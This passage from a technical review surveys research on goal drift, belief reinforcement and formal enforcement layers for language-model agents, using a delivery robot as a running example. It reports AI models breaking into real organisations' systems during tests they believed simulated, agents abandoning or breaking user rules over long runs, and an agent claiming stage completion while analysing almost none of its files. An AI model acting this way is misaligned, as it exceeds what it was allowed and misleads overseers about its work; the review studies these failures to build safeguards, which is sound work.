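| "Unlocked" | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| "Locked" | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The average of the new beliefs is 0.17 × 0.53 + 0.83 × 0.98, which is 0.90 when calculated from the unrounded values. The robot's belief will rise or fall, but the average change from its starting belief is zero.

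To calculate the score, He and colleagues collected many pairs of beliefs from before and after a step of reasoning and fitted a straight line:

```
b_after − b_before = M × b_before + c + error
```

M is the Martingale Score. For a Bayesian reasoner it should be zero, apart from chance variation. A positive score means beliefs that start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, so the model is reinforcing its first impression. With a score of 0.1, two beliefs that start 0.5 apart move, on average, 0.05 further apart in one step.

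He and colleagues tested six models on forecasting questions, opinions from a forum where people invite others to change their minds, and predictions of whether a conference would accept a research paper. A separate model read each step of the reasoning and rated the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. The score was positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, subject and prompt in which the model reasoned alone. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for conference papers and 0.103 for opinions. Instructions to think critically did not reliably reduce the score.

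Higher scores were associated with less accurate forecasts, which supports using the score to measure reasoning quality. This relationship did not appear for conference papers, although acceptance decisions are a noisy standard. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and He and colleagues had not systematically tested models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. The results are therefore a reason to look for self-reinforcing beliefs in newer systems, but they do not provide an estimate of how common such beliefs are there.

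The score tests how a model's beliefs change as it thinks, not how it responds to new information from outside. But the same regression would be easy to run on a coupled system's log, and it could reveal some of that system's errors. If the robot counts every sensor reading twice, an "unlocked" reading takes its belief from 0.90 to 0.12 and a "locked" reading takes it to 0.99, so the average is 0.85 instead of 0.90. If its belief starts at 0.10, the average rises to 0.19. High beliefs fall on average and low ones rise, which gives a negative score. A robot that keeps treating its own summaries as new evidence for what it already believes would tend to have a positive score.

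A model could score zero and still have unsound beliefs. The regression allows for a constant change c, so a model whose confidence in every belief rose by 0.1 at each step would score zero. A model that never updated its beliefs would also score zero, whatever its sensor readings.

### Committing on fabricated evidence

A belief can also affect a system without becoming stronger if the model becomes more willing to act on it. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models questions that nobody can reliably answer, such as whether the price of bitcoin would be higher in 30 days. Each model could give a probability, search the web or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. Any probability counted as a commitment.

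In a test of 40 questions about share prices, the models committed 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question and 54.0% of the time when they also saw a full panel of market indicators. Another experiment replaced the true figures with figures for the same asset on a different date, adjusted so that the panel contained no visible contradictions.

| What the model saw | Share of cases in which it committed |
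|---|---|
| A short panel of market data | 24.5% |
| A full panel with true figures | 37.6% |
| A full panel with six false indicators | 38.3% |
| A full panel in which every figure was false | 36.8% |

The false panels were about as effective as the true one, so the presence of an authoritative display mattered more than the information in it. The models' mistake was to answer a question that even true figures could not settle. They could read the panels, since they were right 99.9% of the time on questions that the same kinds of panel could answer, such as whether an indicator was above a certain value. They had no way to check the figures, so they could not be faulted for missing the false ones.

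Individual models differed widely from these averages. Claude Sonnet 5 committed in 4% of cases with the short panel, 63% with the true full panel and 71% with the six false indicators. Two other Claude models showed the same pattern less strongly. Four models never committed with any panel, although one of them mostly gave unreadable answers. Three others nearly always committed.

Many of these answers also barely count as commitments. As the share of commitments rose from 6.5% to 54.0%, the average distance of the stated probabilities from 50% grew only from 4.7 to 7.7 points. If an answer had to be at least 15 points from 50% to count, the figure for the full panel would be 7.5% instead of 54.0%. An answer of 52% is a fairly honest way to express ignorance, so the effect was much larger on whether the models answered than on how confident they said they were.

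That distinction matters when a language model writes PDDL. The model can't put 52% in the problem file, so it must either include a fact or omit it. A well-formatted status panel for the building might then lead it to write that the corridor is clear, even if nothing on the panel is relevant. If the model had to report a probability instead, the core could detect that the claim was close to a guess.

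One simple remedy Aggarwal tested was asking the models to decide whether the question was answerable before they acted, which reduced commitments in the share-price test from 54.0% to 10.2%. After classifying a question as unpredictable, models answered it only 0.4% of the time. Aggarwal also trained a small model to decline such questions, but it did so only when the required format left room for reasoning. Formalizers often work with strict formats. Huang and colleagues, for instance, told their cautious formalizers to return only a data object containing the two PDDL files. Models that reason privately before answering may not have the same difficulty.

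### When the prompt describes the world wrongly

Language models can give too much weight to a statement in the prompt even when their observations contradict it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had described three of them in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models discounted signs that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

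The four incidents involved no formal planner, and they were found by searching a very large number of test records, so they cannot show how often this happens. The false belief of being in a simulation was also hard for the model itself to correct. A good simulation would include servers that replied realistically, so a model that started out nearly certain it was in one could treat a real reply as only weak evidence that it wasn't. A delivery robot could make the same mistake if its prompt still said "test mode" on its first day in a real office. It might see people, get a reply from the real lock and still unlock door A, assuming that nobody would be affected.

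## Whether an external goal store prevents drift over long runs

A correct instruction can also lose its influence over a long run. Suppose the delivery robot works a ten-hour shift with "leave door A locked" in its prompt throughout. By the afternoon, the language model has to choose each action based on that instruction plus a log of hundreds of earlier actions and many complaints about late parcels. A designer could rely on the model to keep following the instruction, or store the goal outside the model, where ordinary code can repeat it before each decision or block actions that would violate it. The external store may be unnecessary if better language models no longer drift.

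### Drift in the trading simulation

In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues tested four models from 2024 in their stock-trading simulation. Some agents had to maximise profit and others to minimise carbon emissions. The emails and news items favoured the other goal without directly telling the agent to change goals.

Over 30 simulated quarters, agents with a plainly worded profit goal had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, where 1 is the maximum. Agents with an emissions goal scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A more forceful prompt, with the phrase "your one and only goal" and an instruction to ignore the other goal, nearly eliminated the drift.

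That prompt was not enough in a harder test, where the agent first pursued profit as a step towards its main goal of cutting emissions. Once the fund reached a certain size, the agent had to notice this, start buying low-emission stocks and sell the high-emission ones it already held. A second score measured failure to sell:

```
drift through inaction = share of portfolio in high-emission stocks at the end
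                         − the same share in an undisturbed run
```

Negative scores count as zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, even after 64 quarters of seeking profit. But its inaction score reached 0.72 in the hardest version, which combined the longest profit phase with emails urging it to continue. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, without those emails. Inaction scores were generally higher than purchase scores. A delivery robot could also fail through inaction if it stopped using door A when told to but never reported that it had left the door unlocked.

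### Why the older agents drifted

To find the cause, Arike and colleagues altered the history that agents had when it was time to return to the emissions goal.

| Change to the history | Effect on drift |
|---|---|
| One message of the same length, repeating a single token | Much lower for most models |
| The agent's replies and tool results become random text | Rises with the number of random replies |
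| GPT-4o mini continues a history written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Lower than with its own history |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet continues a history written by GPT-4o mini | Some drift in purchases, unlike with its own history |
| No history, but the same portfolio and system prompt | No increase after longer profit phases |

The first row suggests that distance from the system prompt is not the main cause of the drift. Arike and colleagues attribute it mostly to pattern-matching, in which a model whose context contains a long record of buying high-emission stocks keeps buying them. They call the random-text result only suggestive, because most of the correlations behind it were not statistically significant. Removing the history gives stronger evidence that its content matters, though that test used only ten runs per setting.

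The goal was in the prompt in every version, so recording it was not enough to prevent drift. A better design might give the model the stored goal and the current state at each decision and leave out the log, as the Belief-State Engine does for beliefs.

These results provide little evidence about current models. In their earlier technical report, Arike and colleagues advised against using the simulation to compare future models, because it was already too easy for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

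### Newer agents and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of them stayed at or close to zero drift through 30 quarters of pressure.

The models then took over from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued its drift. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but did not pursue it fully. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently followed the system prompt. In a version with a temporary goal lasting 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 reliably returned to zero drift within ten quarters of taking over. The others typically invested new money correctly but kept the unsuitable stocks they had inherited.

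Some of this apparent drift came from an unclear goal. GPT-5-mini had trouble when the prompt did not say that existing holdings counted as part of the budget, but followed the goal consistently when the prompt said so.

Another test replaced the profit goal in the system prompt with the emissions goal after 15 quarters, without announcing the change. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning and Qwen3-235B consistently kept seeking profit. Claude with reasoning did much better, and the GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. A formal core could have the same problem if it updated the stored goal but left the model with a long record of pursuing the old one.

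These findings come from at most ten runs per experiment, and the takeover test after 30 quarters used a single GPT-4o mini history. Inherited drift was much weaker in a second simulation, where agents ordered an emergency-room queue with insured patients first. It could still matter for robots, because one often takes over another's work. If the morning robot went through door A all morning, its log could influence the afternoon robot even though both had the same instruction.

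### Later models and changing requests

Drift can also depend on what the instruction asks for. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) reports that coding agents were much more likely to break a system-prompt constraint if it conflicted with values such as security and privacy. An instruction to keep a door locked fits those values, so a model may follow it more reliably than an instruction to leave the door open for the cleaners.

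Current models have more trouble when users change their minds. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, turned 125 tasks into conversations in which a simulated user added, replaced and withdrew requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 got 59% of the tasks fully right when it received the final request in one message, but only 18% in the hardest conversations. GPT-5.4 fell from 61% to 22%, and all eight models lost at least 34 percentage points. Conversation length explained little of the drop. On average, models scored 0.78 with a single message, 0.73 in conversations with the same number of turns but no changes, and 0.47 in conversations with changes.

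The tests also included an external goal store. A separate language model tracked which requirements were still active, removed withdrawn ones along with any conclusions based on them, and gave the result to the agent, Qwen3.5-122B.

| What the agent receives | Average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation | 0.367 |
| A running summary of the conversation | 0.354 |
| A compressed version of the conversation | 0.392 |
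| The conversation and the tracked requirements | 0.467 |
| The conversation and the exact final requirements | 0.549 |
| The final request in a single message | 0.778 |

Even a perfect record of the goal recovered less than half of the loss. The old conversation was still in the prompt, which suggests that withdrawn requirements kept influencing the agent. A smaller model trained to track the requirements itself gained some of the same benefit without an external store, improving from 0.296 to 0.461.

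### When a summary deletes the goal

Even a better model cannot follow an instruction that is no longer in its context. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) found evidence that models sustain a goal by frequently rereading the task text, rather than by maintaining one continuous internal state. Many agents replace older messages with a short summary to save space, and the summary may leave out the user's conditions.

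In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured this with seven models and nine rules, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company. The agent did unrelated work and then received a request to break the rule. With the full history in context, no model broke the rule. After the history was summarized once, the models broke it in 30% of cases. In a sample of 81 cases with summaries, the models broke the rule in 40% of the cases where the summary omitted it and in none of the 18 where the summary kept it.

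Violations rose most for rules specific to one organisation, from zero to 50%, compared with 6% for general safety rules that models often follow without being told. "Leave door A locked" is closer to an organisation-specific rule. Violations depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of cases after its own summary and 53% after one by DeepSeek.

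Chen fixed this by storing the rule separately and putting it back into the context after every summary. This took about 47 tokens and returned violations to zero. The summaries in these tests were deliberately short, so the problem may be smaller in practice, but the fix adds so few tokens that it is worth using anyway. This result is the clearest evidence that an external record helps, even with models that follow every rule in their context.

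### The Executive architecture

Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, goes further and puts code in charge of everything the agent believes and plans. The system plays unfamiliar games whose rules it has to discover, and works as follows:

1. Code detects what changed on the screen, and a language model interprets the changes.
2. The model proposes goals, hypotheses and experiments by filling in forms with a fixed vocabulary. A program called the Executive rejects any proposal that breaks the rules of the form.
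3. Before an experiment, the system logs a prediction. The Executive accepts the claim being tested only if the prediction matches what happens next.
4. The Executive compiles a plan and stores it, and the model consults it when choosing actions.
5. A goal counts as achieved only when code detects the required events in the log, whatever the model reports.

In a delivery robot built this way, the sentence "taking the corridor, which is clear" could not become a stored fact just because the model wrote it.

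Arjmandi distinguishes two kinds of drift. Abandonment means the agent neither takes the planned action nor acts on the planned object. A binding error means it takes the planned action on the wrong object, such as locking door C instead of door A. The experiment separately removed the stored plan and a set of links that showed the model which objects each goal concerned.

To provide a baseline for measuring abandonment when no plan was stored, the Executive computed the plan that the full system would have stored, but did not show it to the model or carry it out.

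| Stored plan | Goal–object links | Abandonment | Binding errors | Runs that formed a hypothesis about an action's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3 of 3 |
| Yes | No | 0.00 | 0.00 | 3 of 3 |
| No | Yes | 1.00 | 0.00 | 2 of 3 |
| No | No | Undefined | Undefined | 0 of 4 |

Much of the jump from 0.00 to 1.00 follows from how the score works, because an agent that cannot see a plan will rarely match it, even if it is pursuing the same goal sensibly in another way. The result does show that the stored plan controlled what the agent did, which an external store does not guarantee. But we can't conclude from it that agents without a store abandon what their users asked for.

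There were no binding errors, and removing the reminders was unlikely to cause any, because code determined which object each action affected and blocked wrong results from entering the agent's beliefs. A second game gave the same result, with 96.4% adherence to the goal both with and without the links.

Arjmandi checked the validity of the runs with unusual care. The system discarded any run in which more than a quarter of the proposals from one part of the model's work were invalid. This and similar checks eliminated four of the first eight runs. The drift scores also exposed a bug that had assigned 96 clicks to the wrong object in one run.

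But the evidence is limited. The abandonment result comes from one game with three runs per condition, and the score was defined in only two of the three runs without a stored plan. Arjmandi also designed the measure. Most importantly, the system completed no levels in 52 runs, and neither did the simpler comparison systems. An agent that sticks to a useless plan gets a perfect score for abandonment, so the experiment cannot show whether the store helps an agent achieve anything.

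### When changing the plan helps

Changing a plan is often the right response to new information. In *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026) had the small model GPT-5-nano plan 104 tasks on live websites, writing its subgoals in either ordinary language or PDDL. When a subgoal kept failing, the model could revise the plan once. The table compares its plans with human-written ones.

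| | Ordinary language, before | Ordinary language, after | PDDL, before | PDDL, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps matched perfectly | 60.6% | 56.1% | 67.7% | 59.0% |
| Human steps missing | 4.2% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 14.5% |
| Model's steps with no human equivalent | 29.4% | 35.0% | 15.4% | 15.4% |

Replanning moved both kinds of plan further from the human ones. The plans in ordinary language gained unnecessary steps, while the PDDL plans lost steps. But the agents completed more of their subgoals and more tasks after replanning, probably because they had learned how the website worked during the first attempt.

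A higher completion rate for subgoals could mean that the new subgoals were easier, as when a repaired planning problem has a weaker goal. The rise in overall task success is better evidence that replanning helped, although the same small model carried out the tasks and judged the results. The averages also don't show whether the missing steps were essential. In one partial match, the human step was to search for Audis made between 1992 and 2015. The model's step in both formats was to filter for cars made before 2015, so an agent could complete that subgoal and return a car from 1985.

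The study used PDDL only as a format for writing plans, with no formal planner or core to enforce the original request, so it doesn't test whether an enforced goal would have prevented such losses. It does show why a store should not lock everything. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), there is still no standard way to distinguish acceptable adaptation from goal drift. A sensible store for the delivery robot would lock the user's two conditions and leave the route open to change.

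### Recalling a rule and breaking it

In the 2025 trading study, agents that drifted often also misstated their goal. Newer models can state a rule correctly and still break it.

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, gave seven models research briefs with firm constraints and then repeatedly asked them to improve their proposals, for example by making them more novel. Most models stretched or broke at least one constraint in over half of their final proposals, even though the models restated the constraints almost perfectly when asked separately. The restatement did not test memory, because the brief was still in their context.

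The exact rates depend heavily on the judge. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate under both judges, but that rate was 7.9% when Claude Opus 4.6 judged and 42.1% when GPT-5.4 judged itself. Opus classed about nine in ten of the failures as stretched constraints rather than outright violations. Human reviewers of a smaller sample found outright violations in 37% of proposals written under pressure and 8% of those written in one step. Having models revisit the brief along the way helped only some of them.

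An agent may also never look at its external store. In one test reported in *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a coding agent had access to four notes relevant to its task but never consulted them in 114 turns. When the surrounding software inserted the notes into the context, agents used them and even corrected outdated ones. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works and found that research has concentrated more on storing and retrieving such information than on controlling how agents use it.

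In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference that control makes. They collected corrections that one programmer gave coding agents over about two months, such as telling them to delete temporary files before finishing. Six models then worked on new tasks where 29 of these preferences applied.

| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| The task only | 31.6% |
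| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| The relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules as text | 55.0% |
| The relevant rules with explicit checks during the work | 70.1% |

Giving agents the rules as text helped considerably, but they still broke almost half of them. Some agents repeated a rule in their plan and then did not follow it, while others treated it as less important than finishing the task. Checks reduced the failures but did not eliminate them. A rule that door A must stay locked is easier to enforce than many of these preferences, because code can refuse the unlock command.

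### Strong models with and without an enforced store

A second experiment by Zhou and colleagues comes close to testing whether better models make a store unnecessary. Three models learned rules from simulated users, then worked on new tasks with the relevant rules given either as text alone or as text with checks that could reject an action or request a revision. ClawArena tests agents on changing information, and the MemoryArena tasks involve planning trips.

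| Model and test | Violations, text only | Violations, with checks | Task score, text only | Task score, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ClawArena | 55.5% | 39.2% | 78.2 | 78.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, ClawArena | 49.8% | 34.7% | 76.7 | 77.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ClawArena | 84.7% | 68.8% | 72.9 | 72.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, MemoryArena | 14.1% | 12.6% | 91.0 | 91.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, MemoryArena | 14.3% | 13.6% | 56.3 | 56.3 |
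| Claude Haiku 4.5, MemoryArena | 17.2% | 14.5% | 53.7 | 53.4 |

On ClawArena, checks reduced violations by 15 to 16 percentage points for all three models, including the stronger ones. On MemoryArena the improvement was small, and for GPT-5.6 Sol it was well within the variation between simulated users. Task scores hardly changed. These results suggest that the need for enforcement depends more on the task than on the model, though three models are too few to establish that.

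Language models performed some of the checks in the experiment, and the system could still deliver an answer after failing to correct a violation, so the checks did not guarantee compliance. The experiment also did not vary the length of a run, so it could not measure whether the benefit grows over time.

A decisive comparison would use the strongest current models on deliveries that they nearly always complete in short runs. The runs would then become progressively longer, up to a full working day, under four conditions:

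| Condition | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| The user's conditions appear once, at the start | How much the model drifts without help |
| Code repeats them before every action | Whether a reminder is enough |
| Code repeats them and leaves out the old log | Whether the history causes the remaining drift |
| Code repeats them and blocks any action that breaks them | What enforcement adds |

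Some runs would begin with another robot's log of going through door A, and in others the user would actually change the request. Reviewers would compare the outcome with what the user wanted at the time. Comparing it with the stored plan would repeat the problem in Arjmandi's measure, and relying on the blocking code would miss any violation the code does not cover, such as asking a passer-by to open the door. Reviewers would also count completed deliveries, because a robot could keep door A locked all day by never leaving the store room. They would also count legitimate changes that the goal store wrongly refused.

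## What an authoritative formal core guarantees and what it costs

Code that blocks forbidden actions is reliable only if the record it checks them against is accurate. Several recent designs therefore protect that record, with separate rules for goals, progress and beliefs.

### Goals the language model can read but not write

In *Intent-Governed Loops for Accountable Agentic AI*, Haryanto proposes a goal record that an accountable person writes and the agent cannot create, change or revoke. The record contains a statement of purpose in ordinary language, formal conditions that a program can test, guidance for borderline cases, an expiry date, and the name of someone who decides anything outside the record's scope. For the delivery robot, the formal conditions would include door A staying locked, and the guidance might be that the robot should ask before acting in an emergency.

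A separate program, the Enforcer, then applies the record to each action:

1. The language model selects a current goal record and proposes an action from a fixed list, with its reasons and pointers to the evidence.
2. The system marks any conclusion as stale if the evidence behind it has changed.
3. The Enforcer tests the formal conditions. It allows the action, refuses it or refers it to the named person.
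4. If the action passes, a second language model compares it with the purpose and the guidance. This model can stop an action that passed the formal test, but it cannot overturn a refusal.
5. The Enforcer carries out an allowed action, and the system logs the decision.

A proposal to unlock door A fails at step 3, however good the model's reasons sound. The list of actions is fixed, so the model also can't invent a way to lock the door again, as it could if it were free to edit a PDDL domain file. Haryanto presents this as a design and reports no measurements.

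Protecting the record does not help if the model is working from an old copy. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives every rule a version number and a digital signature. Before a critical action, a program checks that the agent has the current rules, that it has the authority to act, and that the action's likely effects are permitted. If the user adds the door condition at noon, a robot that read its instructions at eleven cannot unlock the door under the old rules. The system may learn from repeated violations that a rule is vague or too strict and propose a revision, but the revision must go through the same governance process, so the system cannot rewrite a rule on its own to earn a higher reward.

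Li and colleagues tested part of this design by replaying 4,979 recorded runs in which groups of agents handled private information. Filtering only the final answer reduced leaks in that answer from 27.2% to 2.9% of runs, but 68.8% of runs still leaked information somewhere. When the program also checked messages between agents and writes to memory, the share of runs with any leak fell to 5.7%. The recorded agents could not react to being blocked, and the test concerned privacy rather than goals. The result still supports checking each step as it happens, because many runs with a clean final answer had leaked information along the way.

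### Progress the model can claim but not certify

Even if a model doesn't change its goal, it can wrongly report that it has met it. *StateGate* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by keeping two records of progress. The agent writes the claimed state, but only a program called the orchestrator can write the authoritative state, which determines what happens next.

The orchestrator gives the agent the instructions and tools for one stage at a time. When the agent reports that it has finished, a validator checks for evidence, such as the files the stage should have produced. If anything is missing, the orchestrator tells the agent what is missing and runs the stage again. After a fixed number of failures, it stops and reports them. If the delivery robot claimed "parcel delivered, door A locked", the evidence would be a parcel scan in room B and a reading from the lock.

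The test was a security audit in which agents had to find a hidden flaw in a program's login system.

| System | Files decompiled | Files analysed | Flaw found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One long prompt | 6 | 6 | No |
| Workflow divided into stages | 0 | 0 | No |
| Stages with checks between them | 25,232 | 19 | No |
| StateGate | 178 | 178 | Yes |

The third system still relied on the agent's own account of its work within each stage, so the agent could produce thousands of files and read almost none of them. The comparison covers only one task, with one result per system, so it illustrates the failure well but can't show how often StateGate would prevent it.

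Huang and colleagues also argue that compliance with formal checks does not depend on how long the context is. If each of m checks fails with probability δ, compliance is

```
(1 − δ)^m
```

This formula doesn't depend on context length, but it gives 100% compliance only if the checks never fail. With 20 checks that each fail 1% of the time, it gives 82%. Compliance also means only that the checks passed. For example, a validator that counts files will accept worthless ones, although producing them takes the agent some effort.

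### Beliefs that need evidence to change

Alqithami (2026), in *Preregistered Belief Revision Contracts*, has designers decide in advance which kinds of evidence permit which changes of belief. The contracts are meant for groups of language models that might talk one another into an answer, but a planner's belief store faces a similar risk from a single model's repeated summaries. A program called the router holds a probability for each hypothesis on a fixed list and handles incoming messages as follows:

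1. It collects the evidence tokens attached to the messages. A token is a record that a program can check, such as a tool result or a signed sensor reading.
2. It discards tokens that fail the check.
3. It goes through the contract's conditions in a fixed order and selects the first one that applies.
4. It makes the change that the contract attaches to that condition, and stores a certificate of the evidence that permitted it.
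5. If no condition applies, it uses a fallback. This may lower its confidence, but it cannot change the leading hypothesis or increase confidence in it.

If the delivery robot's contract accepts only camera readings as evidence about the corridor, the language model's sentence "taking the corridor, which is clear" has no valid token, and repeating it doesn't change the core's beliefs. But a signature proves only where a token came from. If a model mislabels the camera image before the system signs the label, the router accepts the wrong label.

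In 3,000 cases from a test of peer pressure, the system kept its answers when other agents offered no valid evidence, as the rule requires. A second test, on 200 scientific claims, allowed evidence. Accuracy was 53.0% with the contract, 49.0% without it, and 61.5% when a model answered directly from clean retrieved documents. The contract produced 20 helpful changes and 12 harmful ones, a net gain too small to rule out chance. Alqithami states that the method controls which changes a system accepts but does not establish that they are true.

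A contract also needs a way to recognise evidence that only looks independent, such as five log entries that seem to come from five sources but derive from one remark. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose recording each belief change, the evidence for it and how reliable the source was. Their "cognitive firewall" would limit or reject changes that owe more to persuasive framing than to evidence.

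Some beliefs are general lessons that no single reading can settle. After one quick delivery, for example, a robot might conclude that it should use door A whenever the corridor is busy. Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, treat such a lesson as a hypothesis and try to refute it before storing it. The language model must state when the lesson applies, what it changes, what effect to expect and how to check for that effect. The system then adopts the lesson temporarily and runs three groups of tests. Target tests are cases where the lesson should help. Falsification tests are cases chosen to expose it as too broad, such as deliveries where door A must stay locked. Regression tests are tasks the agent could already do. With the default settings, the commit gate is

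```
commit if   average gain on target tests         ≥ 0.03
     and    failure rate on falsification tests  ≤ 0.05
     and    average loss on regression tests     ≤ 0.01
```

If a lesson helps but fails in an identifiable kind of case, the system narrows the lesson's scope once and retests it. Otherwise, the system rejects the lesson.

Across the experiments, 3.6% of the lessons the system stored were harmful. Without falsification tests, the figure rose to 10.6%. In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected 101 that had passed the target tests, and these failed an average of 23% of their falsification tests. When a language model judged the lessons instead, success on a set of web tasks fell from 39.8% to 36.7%.

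These are the best measured effects of any gate on beliefs described here, but they depend on tasks whose outcome a program can verify. By default, each lesson faces only 16 falsification tests, so a lesson that would fail in 17% of such cases still has about a one in 20 chance of passing them all. No set of tests can establish whether the trolley is in the corridor now, because that requires a new observation.

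### Restoring beliefs from a protected record

Every gate lets some errors through, and small errors can add up. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting the total error by keeping both a working memory that the agent can edit and a log of raw observations that it can only add to. The system periodically corrects the memory against the log.

Suppose each edit adds at most ε of error. After T edits, the total is at most T × ε. Now suppose the system restores the memory every N edits. However long the run, fewer than N edits have taken place since the last restoration, so only their errors and whatever the restoration left behind can remain:

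```
without restoration:   error ≤ T × ε
with restoration:      error ≤ N × ε + e
```

If ε is 0.001, the limit after 1,000 edits is 1.0 without restoration. Restoring the memory every 50 edits lowers the limit to 0.05 + e, where e is the error left immediately after a restoration.

Both lines are upper limits, so they don't prove that an unrestored memory drifts in proportion to T. Some errors might cancel out. Lam and colleagues propose experiments to test the prediction but report none.

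The argument also assumes that e stays small however long the run lasts, which means assuming that the record is right. Suppose the protected record holds the robot's first formal goal, and the translation left out door A. The system then restores the faulty goal every 50 edits, deleting any correction the user has made to the working copy but not to the record. Restoring more often makes this worse, because it deletes those corrections sooner.

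Storing the user's exact words avoids that mistake, but a language model then has to translate them again after each restoration and may make a new one. A log of sensor readings is no safer if the camera was wrong, because the log keeps the false reading permanently. The argument limits how far the memory can drift from the record, but it limits drift from the truth only if the record is accurate. Corrections therefore have to go into the record as well as the working copy.

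### When a language model writes the rules

Writing formal rules by hand is slow, so some systems have a language model propose them. Gokhale, Srivastava and Bullo (2025), in *LogicGuard*, used one model to choose actions and another, the critic, to study completed runs and write rules in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time. The rules have the form

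```
G( condition → X( permitted or forbidden action ) )
```

G means "always" and X means "at the next step". One rule for the game Minecraft forbids making a wooden pickaxe if the agent already has one. Ordinary code checks each proposed action against the rules. If the action breaks a rule, the first model has to choose again.

With these rules, agents completed 72% of 100 simulated household tasks, up from 47%. The critic worked on failed tasks for up to two rounds, so some of the gain may have come simply from trying again. In Minecraft, the share of actions that failed fell from 23% to 4.5%, and the average number of actions agents needed to mine a diamond fell from 45.5 to 35.8.

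The checker enforces these rules exactly, but they are easy to remove. If the acting model keeps trying to break a rule, the system deletes it after a fixed number of attempts, assuming the rule is too restrictive. If the rules together forbid every action, the system falls back on a minimal set written by people. Both measures make sense for a rule about spare pickaxes, but if the first were applied to door A, a robot could unlock the door by trying enough times.

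Gokhale and colleagues distinguish safety rules, which experts write, from performance rules, which the critic learns, although their experiments used only rules from the critic. A delivery robot would need that distinction so that the condition on door A could not be deleted automatically, while the critic could still propose faster routes freely. Authority would remain with whoever writes the safety rules, chooses the terms the critic can use in its own rules, and decides when a rule may lapse, since the formal notation alone provides no authority.

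### Correct according to a specification and a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the general form of the guarantee a formal core can give. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it fails to. For the delivery robot, the domain file is a simple world model, the rule about door A is a specification, and a plan validator is the verifier. LLM-Modulo can let a language model write the plan because the guarantee doesn't depend on who or what wrote it.

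The guarantee becomes weaker if the world model may be wrong. Suppose a proof covers n steps and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each. The specification then holds in the real world with probability at least

```
(1 − ε)^n
```

With an error probability of 0.001 per step, a proof that covers 500 steps supports only 61% confidence.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things a person might do and proving that the system is safe in every case. In an office where any coworker can open door A, no plan passes this test. The user asked for the door to stay locked, but the core can guarantee only that the robot will not unlock it.

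Critics might object that the world is too complex for any adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would itself be evidence that accurate models are possible, and that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a formal model at least makes explicit. The third reply is convincing, but the second is less so, because an AI might predict the world well using a model that nobody can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that accuracy and interpretability may conflict when a model has to describe human behaviour.

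### From a correct result to a correct report

The proof covers the formal result but not the sentence that reports it to the user. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (Huang and Deng, June 2026) examines this reporting step for yes-or-no questions. A language model turns the question into a formula, and a solver returns a verdict with a certificate that an independent program can check. A language model then reports the verdict in words.

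For example, a planner might prove that no route exists while door A stays locked. The model could report this correctly and still conclude that the parcel will arrive in ten minutes. Huang and Deng compare three ways to catch such errors.

| What a program compares | Errors it misses |
|---|---|
| The verdict as the answer states it, with the solver's verdict | The answer states the verdict correctly but draws the opposite conclusion |
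| The answer's conclusion, with the verdict as the answer states it | The answer gets both wrong in the same way |
| The answer's conclusion, with the solver's verdict | None |

The first check cannot distinguish a wrong answer of this kind from a correct one, because it receives the same information in both cases. The second cannot either, because an answer that gets both parts wrong looks like a correct answer for the opposite verdict. Only the third compares what the user will conclude with what the solver found.

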